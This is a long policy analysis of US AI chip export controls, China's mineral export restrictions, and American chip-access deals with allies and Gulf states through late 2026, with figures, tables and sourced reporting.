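Other measures show a much smaller gap. Stanford's survey put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reports in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found the gap had fallen from 15% early in the year to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimates that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind.

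A gap of 3% and a gap of eight months can both be right, because two models that get nearly every question right, as in competition mathematics, will have close scores even if one is much better at harder work. Differences show up more clearly in long or unfamiliar tasks. In a British and American test of cyberattack ability in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). This result is more relevant to the controls than a narrow gap in mathematics because cyberattacks are among the uses that worry American officials most.

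Chinese developers compete well on price. DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs. V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, in the month to early October. Denying China chips does not prevent this kind of success, because companies outside China can run an open-weight Chinese model on their own Nvidia chips.

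### What developers and companies report

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. More recently, Moonshot said it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

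Developers have reasons to exaggerate chip shortages, which can excuse a late model and support a request for government help. Their purchases are harder to dismiss as evidence. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that China has built a lot of computing capacity, but not all of it is easy to use. Domestic chips often need different software, so developers spend time adapting their models to each one.

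Some of the best statistical evidence on the controls concerns American companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024) compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls with other American firms. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, followed by declines in profits, employment and bank lending. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. These results support Nvidia's complaint that the controls are expensive for American sellers, but the study covers controls on many technologies and does not measure their effect on Chinese AI.

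The same kind of comparison is difficult for Chinese AI developers because the chip controls apply to all of them. An alternative is to compare developers on the Entity List with those that are not. The United States added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to the list in January 2025. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis still placed Z.ai's models close to the frontier, along with those of Alibaba and Moonshot, which were not on the list. Being listed does not seem to have ruined Z.ai. But this compares only three companies, and Alibaba and Moonshot could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips either, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the chip controls.

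### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Measuring the effect of the controls requires an estimate of how many chips China would have bought without them. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had provided 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia's chips make up about 60% of the world's AI computing power, so if that share of revenue had continued, Chinese companies would now own 12 to 15% of the world total in Nvidia chips alone. They actually own 8 or 9%, counting chips from all makers and smuggled ones. This rough comparison suggests that China would have substantially more computing power without the controls, though its share would have fallen anyway because American buyers have bought so many chips since 2023.

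China's recent chip shortage is also partly its own choice. BIS had approved some of the H200s that Chinese companies lacked in 2026, but the Chinese government had not let the chips in. Smuggling and rentals, however, gave Chinese developers chips that the controls aimed to deny them. The quality of Chinese models therefore reflects the effect of leaky controls and may understate the effect of strict ones.

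Model quality also depends only partly on computing power. Better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with fewer chips, and a chip shortage encourages developers to look for such algorithms. Followers can also learn from leaders through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The model learns some of the same skills without its developer repeating all the experiments behind them. This may explain how Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with so few chips. If so, a small gap does not mean that they could take the lead.

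American AI companies began to clamp down on distillation in November 2026, just as BIS restricted rented chips, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If the gap widens in 2027, analysts will have trouble telling which measure caused it. CAISI's comparison also covers only publicly released models, so it could miss a change in the models developers keep for their own use.

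On the evidence so far, the controls have very probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers and made their work slower and more expensive. They have not stopped those developers from producing models that many people want to use. It is not known how much of the seven- or eight-month gap between American and Chinese models is due to the controls.

### China's response to the November 2026 rule

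China protested the day after the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented computing power. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He objected that the rule interferes with China's trade with other countries, since it requires licences for chips going to five other countries.

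The commerce ministry went further and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. It also said that the rule departed from what the two countries' presidents had agreed, and called for talks (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). China had a reason to leave room for a deal, because Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet within days (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

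Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure in these statements. Refusing American chips would do little harm to the United States if it no longer wants to sell the best ones. China could do more harm by restricting minerals again, as it did before the truce of late 2025.

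## How do countries manage their dependence on Chinese minerals and components?

China can retaliate against American chip controls by restricting mineral exports, because it refines most of the world's supply of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). It also mines about 60% of the world's rare earths, refines more than 90% and makes nearly 90% of the permanent magnets, according to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American dependence.

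### What the minerals do

These metals matter for the equipment around an AI processor and the machines that make it, though the processor itself contains very little of any of them. Gallium compounds can handle higher voltages and frequencies than silicon, so manufacturers use them in efficient power supplies, the lasers of optical links and military radar. Germanium goes into optical fibre and the infrared lenses of night-vision equipment and missiles.

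Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Neodymium makes the strongest permanent magnets, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps them magnetized when they get hot. These magnets drive hard disks and cooling fans in data centres, position wafers inside lithography machines and move the fins of guided missiles. Yttrium coatings protect the inside of etching machines. Several rare earths are also used in sputtering targets, which are discs that a machine knocks atoms off to coat a wafer.

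Rare earths are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate, because they occur together and react almost identically. Each tank of solvent in a refinery separates the elements only slightly, so the dissolved ore has to pass through hundreds of tanks. The United States has a large rare earth mine at Mountain Pass in California, but until 2025 its owner, MP Materials, sent much of the ore concentrate to China for refining.

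Refiners recover traces of gallium as a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material of aluminium, and most germanium comes from zinc smelting or coal ash. A country with plenty of bauxite produces no gallium unless its refineries install extra equipment, and most refiners outside China have not done so because gallium would earn them so little compared with alumina. China's subsidies, weak environmental enforcement and large scale also made rare earth production unprofitable elsewhere.

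This chokepoint differs from ASML's because Western chemists know how to separate rare earths. Their companies have mostly lacked prices high enough to keep a refinery in business.

### From licences to a ban

China's Ministry of Commerce announced export licensing for gallium and germanium on July 3, 2023 (China Justice Observer, *China Imposes Export Controls on Gallium and Germanium*, 2023). The Dutch government had published new limits on lithography exports three days earlier. According to Deloitte, the Chinese rule took effect on August 1 and covered 14 items, eight containing gallium and six containing germanium. It applied to every destination. A former vice minister of commerce called it "just the beginning of China's countermeasures" and said stricter technology controls on China would lead to stronger countermeasures, according to LexBlog.

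China's Ministry of Commerce imposed export controls specifically on the United States on December 3, 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (Ministry of Commerce, 2024) banned exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. It also banned "in principle" the sale of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer. Foreigners who pass these goods on to Americans in breach of the bans face legal action, so a German trader who resold Chinese gallium to a Texan company would break Chinese law.

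The ban had less effect than it seemed to, because licensing had already stopped direct shipments of gallium and germanium metal to the United States. Chinese customs recorded none in the first ten months of 2024.

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. *Announcement No. 18 of 2025*, from the commerce ministry and the customs administration, covers the metals, their oxides and alloys, and many sputtering targets and magnets that contain them. This includes neodymium magnets that contain dysprosium, although neodymium itself is not listed.

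### The October 2025 rules on foreign-made goods

In October 2025 the ministry added five more rare earths and claimed authority over goods made in other countries. The law firm White & Case, in *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, notes that China had never before required foreign companies to get its permission to export goods from one foreign country to another.

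*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2025) required a Chinese licence for foreign-made magnets, sputtering targets and parts containing them if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. It also required one if the maker had used Chinese rare earths together with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet making or recycling. Under the 0.1% rule, a German company would need China's permission to sell an American customer a $2,000 motor module containing $2 of Chinese dysprosium.

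Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* compares the notice to the American foreign direct product rule. The technology test works in much the same way as that rule. The value test is closer to another American rule, which covers foreign goods with a minimum share of American content. China's threshold was far lower than the American one, which is usually 25%, or 10% for the most restricted destinations.

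The notice also copied an ownership test that BIS had adopted less than two weeks earlier, barring sales, in principle, to companies at least half owned by a listed one. The ministry would decide case by case on sales for research on AI with potential military uses, and for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory with 256 or more layers, or the machines and materials for either. TSMC, Samsung, Micron and ASML's customers could have needed its approval for some supplies.

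The commerce ministry defended such controls as common international practice, according to SMM, a Chinese metals information company. The two tests for foreign-made goods were due to start on December 1, 2025, but never did, because Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October.

### What applies in December 2026

As its part of the truce, China suspended six of the October announcements until November 10, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China suspends some rare earths, lithium battery export control measures* (2025). A separate notice, *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025), suspended the second clause of China's ban on certain exports to the United States until November 27, 2026.

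China extended both suspensions for a short time in November 2026. The October rules are suspended until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the ban on sales to the United States is suspended until January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

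| Chinese control | Who needs permission | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences (2023) | Exporters to any country | In force |
| Ban on dual-use sales to US military users (2024) | Nobody can get it | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US (2024) | Refusal in principle | On hold to January 27, 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | Exporters to any country | In force |
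| Licences for five more rare earths (October 2025) | Exporters to any country | On hold to January 10, 2027 |
| Rules on foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Foreign companies | On hold to January 10, 2027 |

Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the military ban still applies, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) confirms that the April licensing rules also remain in force. An American company can therefore buy gallium again, but its Chinese supplier needs a licence, which the ministry can refuse or delay.

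The two governments have described the truce differently. In November 2025 the White House announced that China would issue general licences for American users and called this the de facto removal of the controls imposed since 2023, but China's notices suspended much less. A year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer were still urging China to carry out the Busan terms, according to *US urges China to meet rare earths commitments ahead of Trump-Xi meetings* (Acharya and Lawder, 2026).

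China's licensing system looks permanent. China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) describes a shift to more comprehensive oversight of the whole supply chain. Licence applications also give China information, much as American ones do for BIS. According to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, China has used applications to map its rivals' defence industries.

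### Measured effects

American imports of the rare earth compounds and metals under export control fell 75%, from an average of 76.8 tonnes a month between June 2024 and March 2025 to 19.3 tonnes between November 2025 and September 2026. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports this calculation by Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of CSIS. Some American buyers may have stocked up before April 2025, which would exaggerate the fall, but imports still stayed low for nearly a year after the truce.

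China's exports of magnets to the United States have recovered much better. They fell to 46 tonnes in May 2025, but in August 2026 they were 512 tonnes, only 13% less than a year earlier, though 20% less than in July, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). China thus sells American manufacturers finished magnets more readily than the materials they would need to make their own. This fits an effort to keep the profitable later steps in China, but it may also reflect the fact that many buyers of raw materials work for the American military.

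Yttrium oxide cost about $6 a kilogram in January 2025. By November it cost about $270 in Europe but only about $7 in China, according to the price-reporting firm Argus. This gap gives manufacturers a strong reason to move production to China, and it gives smugglers a reason to take yttrium out of the country.

Some metals reach American buyers through other countries. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony. China has the same problem with diversion of metals that the United States has with chips. Metal is harder to trace than a server because a smelter can mix it with other metal.

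Carmakers stopped production first. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it was short of magnets, and Suzuki paused its Swift line in Japan. CLEPA, the European association of car-parts makers, said in June that its members had filed hundreds of licence applications and China had approved only about a quarter of them. Chip factories use smaller amounts than carmakers and usually hold more stock.

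### How Nexperia's chips stopped car factories

Nexperia, a company in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes and transistors that often cost a few cents each. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but a factory in Dongguan, China, packages about 70% of the finished parts.

BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the agency's ownership rule of September 29, 2025, extended the same restrictions to Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of goods to take control of Nexperia's major decisions, citing fears that its chief executive was moving technology and production to China. A court in Amsterdam suspended him. Dutch court papers show that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace him to get an exemption.

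On October 4 China barred exports from the packaging plant in Dongguan. The Dutch government controlled the headquarters but could do nothing about the plant. Carmakers had only weeks of stock, and although other companies make similar parts, carmakers test a substitute for months before they approve it. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. It estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual profit by 150 billion yen, about $1 billion.

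The Dutch government had acted partly to prevent a future loss of supply, but its order caused one within a week. China began to exempt civilian orders in November, after the Busan truce, and the Dutch suspended their order on November 19. The company remained divided. Its European side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan over a payment dispute, and its Chinese side looked for wafers from Chinese suppliers.

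### What Japan gained after 2010

In September 2010 Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands, and Chinese rare earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months. China denied imposing an embargo. At the time, Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China. The Japanese government set aside roughly 100 billion yen for new mines, recycling and substitutes, and in 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz provided $250 million to Lynas, an Australian miner that refines in Malaysia. Japanese manufacturers also redesigned magnets to use less dysprosium. By the early 2020s China's share of Japan's rare earth purchases had fallen to about 60%.

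The formula by Clayton and colleagues can be used to estimate the effect of Japan's shift of 30 percentage points away from China. If rare earths are as easy to substitute as ordinary goods, a complete Chinese cut-off would raise prices by 20% instead of 58%. If they are as hard to substitute as financial services, the increase would be about threefold instead of 19-fold. But the formula assumes that other suppliers can expand freely, which Lynas cannot.

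An average also understates dependence on China for some minerals. Japan still relied on China for nearly all its dysprosium and terbium. Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026) reports that China again restricted dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, in a dispute over Taiwan, and that Baskaran and Martin find China's controls now hit Japan and the United States hardest.

### Stockpiles, price floors and recycling

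A stockpile is the quickest remedy and, for some metals, a cheap one. The United States uses about 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, several times the price before China's export controls, a year's supply would cost $20 million. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion. A stock that prevented even a tenth of that loss would pay for itself in a single crisis. However, stockpiled metal can replace imported gallium wafers only if someone in the country can make the wafers.

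Japan aims to stockpile about 60 days' supply of most rare metals and 180 days' supply of some. In February 2026 the United States launched Project Vault, a reserve of about $12 billion, of which a government bank lends $10 billion. Participating manufacturers pay towards storage and interest and can draw on the metals they have reserved. But buying for a reserve during a shortage raises prices for everyone else.

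A price floor keeps a new refinery open when Chinese prices fall. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, when the market price was about $60. It also bought $400 million of shares and promised to take all the magnets from a planned factory if other buyers did not. MP Materials aims to refine about 6,000 tonnes a year. At the July 2025 price, the guarantee on that amount would cost:

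($110 − $60) × 6,000,000 kg = $300 million a year

If a cut-off would cost $10 billion (an invented number) and the refinery could prevent all of that loss, the guarantee would be worth its price if the chance of a cut-off were above 3% a year. The guarantee costs less when market prices rise. Its main weakness is that it covers neodymium and praseodymium, which are not among the 12 elements that China put under export control in 2025. A $150 million government loan is meant to help the refinery also separate the heavier elements, which are under control.

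Recycling helps most where the scrap is clean. About 30% of the germanium used worldwide comes from recycling, much of it from factory waste. Recyclers recover less than 1% of the rare earths in discarded products, because the magnets that contain them are small and often glued in place. The European Union wants recycling to meet 25% of its yearly use of strategic raw materials by 2030, but rare earths are far from that level.

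### New refineries and magnet plants

Lynas produced separated dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, the first commercial output outside China. Several larger projects are following.

| Project | Planned output | Cost or public support | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa and Sojitz, Western Australia | 100 tonnes of gallium a year, about a tenth of world supply | Investment by the US, Japanese and Australian governments | End of 2026 |
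| Iluka, Western Australia | 17,500 tonnes of rare earth oxides a year | A$1.7 to 1.8 billion | 2027 |
| MP Materials, United States | 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year | $400 million of shares, plus the price floor | 2028 |
| Korea Zinc, Tennessee | Zinc, with gallium, germanium and antimony | $7.4 billion | From 2029 |
| India's magnet scheme | 6,000 tonnes of magnets a year | 72.8 billion rupees, about $800 million | Not fixed |

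China supplied 85 to 90% of India's permanent magnets by quantity in recent years, according to IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026). SMM's *China's Rare Earth Export Controls Temporarily Suspended for One Year* reports that a US magnet plant in Sumter, South Carolina, planned to reach 2,000 tonnes a year in early 2026, and that the Round Top heavy rare earth mine in Texas has moved its opening forward to 2028.

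Gallium could become the easiest Chinese mineral to replace. One addition to an existing alumina refinery would supply five times what the United States uses, without a new mine. Rare earths will take longer. Gleason (2026), in *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi*, expects American dependence to last well into the 2030s, and *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* expects most new projects to reach full scale only around 2035. Governments have signed many agreements to speed this up, including more than 40 signed by the United States since January 2025, but Baskaran notes that most are not legally binding. Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, also covers minerals.

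### Why private buyers rarely pay for spare capacity

Given Honda's loss, carmakers seem foolish not to hold more cheap chips. Suppose a carmaker builds a million cars a quarter, each with $10 of simple chips. Three months of extra stock would cost $10 million to buy and perhaps $1 million a year in interest and storage. If a stoppage would cost $1 billion, the extra stock is worth holding whenever the chance of a stoppage is above 0.1% a year.

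But a car contains thousands of different parts, and the company does not know which one will run out. Its purchasing managers often cannot tell who packages their suppliers' chips or refined the metal in their suppliers' magnets. Protecting every part would cost far more than $1 million a year, and most of the spending would never prove useful.

Paying for a new refinery is even harder to justify. A manufacturer that pays $110 for a metal its competitor buys at $60 loses money in every normal year. In a crisis the competitor would try to buy from the same refinery, so it would gain some of the protection without having paid for it. Investors also risk a sudden fall in price. Molycorp, which owned Mountain Pass before MP Materials, expanded after prices soared in 2011 and went bankrupt in 2015, after China's exports recovered and prices fell. Any lender to a new refinery has to consider that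 China could lower prices again simply by granting more export licences.

So governments end up paying, with good reason, because a shortage also harms the army and the wider economy, and no single buyer would take that harm into account. But officials must then choose which companies survive, and a company with a guaranteed price has less reason to cut its costs.

### Did minerals soften American chip controls?

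In 2025 China used its minerals to regain access to some American technology. The United States restricted sales of chip design software to China in late May, then lifted the restrictions in early July under a deal in which China agreed to release rare earths. Later in July the United States again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked to the agreement on magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the H20 decision, so minerals were probably not the only cause.

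The clearest exchange involves the ownership rule, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security suspended when China suspended its October controls. The two suspensions now end on the same day. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that both governments announced their extensions on November 9, three days after a video call.

China's minerals have not gained it access to the most valuable items, including ASML's EUV machines, separately sold HBM and Nvidia's B200. Nor did they prevent the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, which could hurt China a great deal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas rentals by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times. China still extended its suspension of the gallium ban eight days after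 the administration announced the rule.

Chinese analysts interviewed by The Straits Times described this as patience. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China still has "a re-escalation switch" it can use if the next American measure goes further. Xi also has reasons to keep the truce, which lowered American tariffs and gives him calmer relations with the United States before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

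American officials disagree about how much to risk. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and much of the National Security Council staff supported broader chip limits, while Lutnick wanted a softer approach, according to an IANS summary of New York Times reporting. Some supporters of a tough policy feared that Trump would trade away the new rule in his talks with Xi. He had not done so by early December. The two men were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Florida, a few weeks before the suspensions end.

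## On what terms do allies and partners get American chips?

Even a country friendly to the United States needs to know how many American AI chips it can buy, on what conditions, and how long the offer will last. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to set these terms with a single worldwide rule. The Trump administration dropped that rule and has negotiated with countries one at a time, and has also invited them to sign joint declarations under the name Pax Silica. Each of these is an allied access arrangement, meaning a rule, agreement or promise that gives a friendly country controlled chips, computing power or models on better terms than others get.

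### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country but exempted many buyers. The bureau argued that thieves or smugglers could get chips even in an allied country with strong export controls. But it thought foreign companies would find uses for AI that American firms would miss, and it expected American developers to need large data centres abroad. It therefore wanted the largest clusters to go where the risk of diversion was low.

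The rule put 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, in a first group that could buy without limit. China and the other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. Everyone else, from Portugal and Israel to India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), fell into a middle group, where each country had a cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027 combined:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900 H100s

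790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 21,900 B200s

A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per company each year, did not count towards the cap.

Large companies could avoid the cap by earning trusted status, which required meeting American security standards. A company headquartered in the United States or the first group could build in most middle-group countries if it kept at least 75% of its advanced computing power in the United States and the first group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A company from the middle group could apply for trusted status in a single country, which would let it install up to about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027. The rule also introduced the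 first American export control on the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

Many partners objected to being ranked. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group, although the EU is a single market. A cloud company could serve Polish customers from Frankfurt without limit but would face the cap if it built a data centre in Warsaw. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries unsure of their future supply would turn to China. For most countries, 50,000 H100s would have been plenty in 2025. The cap mattered more to governments planning very large data centres. BIS set it in computing power, so it would have allowed fewer chips with each new generation.

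The rule's great advantage was that buyers could read it and work out what they were allowed. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS promised a replacement but, as Morrison Foerster notes, did not fully establish what it would look like. The November 2026 rule then removed most of the old one from the regulations, including the control on model parameters. It also introduced licence requirements for five countries, all of which had been in the middle group.

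### The deal with the UAE

President Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, and two days later he announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, that is enough electricity for 2.5 to 3.3 million chips. Reuters reported that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and the rest to American companies building there.

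The first part of the campus is a one-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE. G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. This division reassures the American government, but it leaves companies under American law in control of much of the computing power in the UAE.

G42 gave up a lot before it got any chips of its own. It agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies under an arrangement tied to a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft in 2024. In 2025 the UAE government promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, prevent diversion, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was getting.

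American officials held back licences for the chips for months, partly because they wanted to see the promised investment first. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the UAE under earlier licences and now had permission for another 60,400. Together these have about as much computing power as 26,000 H100s. Later that month the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

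Even if each of these had only the TPP of a B200, the total would be:

35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP

That is 60% more than the Diffusion Rule's cap for the entire country over three years, though G42 might have avoided the cap by gaining trusted status. But it is small compared with the announced plans. At up to 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would need up to about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the 200 megawatts due to open in 2026 as the first part of Stargate UAE. The authorisation sets an upper limit and does not show how many chips arrived.

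### The deal with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, received the same authorisation as G42 on the same day. Humain and Nvidia had just announced that Humain might install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, and the authorisation covered about 6% of that number. Humain plans to own much of its computing power and rent it to others, including a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI. It promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and Saudi Arabia pledged to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States.

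Supporters of both deals argue that the Gulf states have money and electricity, and would have bought from Huawei if the United States had refused. This argument was stronger for the long run than for 2026, when Huawei could not make enough chips for China. Critics worry more about the chips' location, because both governments have close commercial ties with China and because a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips gives its host some influence over the American companies that come to rely on it. Having American operators reduces the worry about China more than the worry about the host's influence, since the data centres are still in the Gulf.

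These deals gave the Gulf states access to far more chips than the old cap would have allowed. But the conditions are mostly private, and each new shipment can require another decision in Washington. If a Gulf government disappoints the United States on investment or China, BIS can leave the next application pending.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration has a different offer for countries with less money. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers. A package includes chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for a field such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees.

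The programme does not relax export controls. A group that wants to build a data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence for the chips unless the buyer has an American parent company, so the programme helps most where the obstacle is money. A complete package is convenient for a health ministry with few engineers, but it also makes the ministry harder for any competitor to win back, because replacing one part may mean replacing the software that depends on it.

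The administration states this aim openly. In a speech at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, the State Department's Jacob Helberg said the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". He also complained that America's opponents were using dependence on their supplies "as a leash".

### What Pax Silica's members have signed

Helberg also runs Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"). Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists 25 signatories by August 2026. Later additions brought the total to 26 countries and the European Union. Canada and Taiwan, the home of TSMC, are only observers.

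The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Its signatories "encourage" joint projects, "seek" solutions and "intend" to strengthen security cooperation. They will also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration sets no quantities or deadlines and has no complaints procedure, so a signatory could refuse to sell a partner any chips without breaking it. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed the text is a political statement and not legally binding.

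BIS does not decide who needs a chip licence by looking at the list of signatories either:

| Country | Pax Silica status | Does a locally owned buyer need a licence for H100s? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Founding signatory | No |
| Canada | Observer | No |
| Singapore | Founding signatory | Yes, since November 2026 |
| UAE | Signatory | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Not a signatory | Yes |

Membership in Pax Silica may still help an application, because officials have discretion over licences. But Humain got its authorisation without Saudi Arabia joining, and G42 got its authorisation before Pax Silica existed.

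### The June 2026 summit

At a second summit in Washington on June 25, 2026, nine more signatories joined Pax Silica, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU. Helberg called the partnership "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" (IANS, *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). He announced a training programme with Stanford University and a system called Pax Pass, which would verify and speed up shipments of valuable AI goods, starting in Panama.

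The summit also produced a separate declaration on AI opportunity, which asks governments to put promoting AI ahead of restricting it. Thirty-five countries signed it, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). It was the easier text to sign because it commits countries to little more than a shared outlook.

European governments disagreed about joining. France was among the strongest critics and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents signing as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty and mentions it alongside a new law to strengthen the EU's own chip supply. These positions are closer than they sound, because the declaration is non-binding and does not prevent the EU from building its own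 industry. However, it does not give European buyers a right to American chips in the meantime.

Pax Silica has led to few projects so far. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but finds few tangible results, and urges the administration to announce actual investments and mineral purchases. The State Department said in March 2026 it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no confirmation in public records that the government had spent any of that money, or that it had awarded the contract for the cargo system in Panama, for which the department had proposed up to $50 million.

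The United States wants to build an industrial zone in the Philippines about the size of 3,000 football fields. Tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against it, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

### The letter about China's organisation

In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan joined it a few weeks after signing the Pax Silica Declaration and is the only country known to have joined both. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, which makes it valuable to both sides.

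Reuters then obtained a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed the AI opportunity text. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "a commitment" and does not name China. It was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department would send it or whether the wording would change first.

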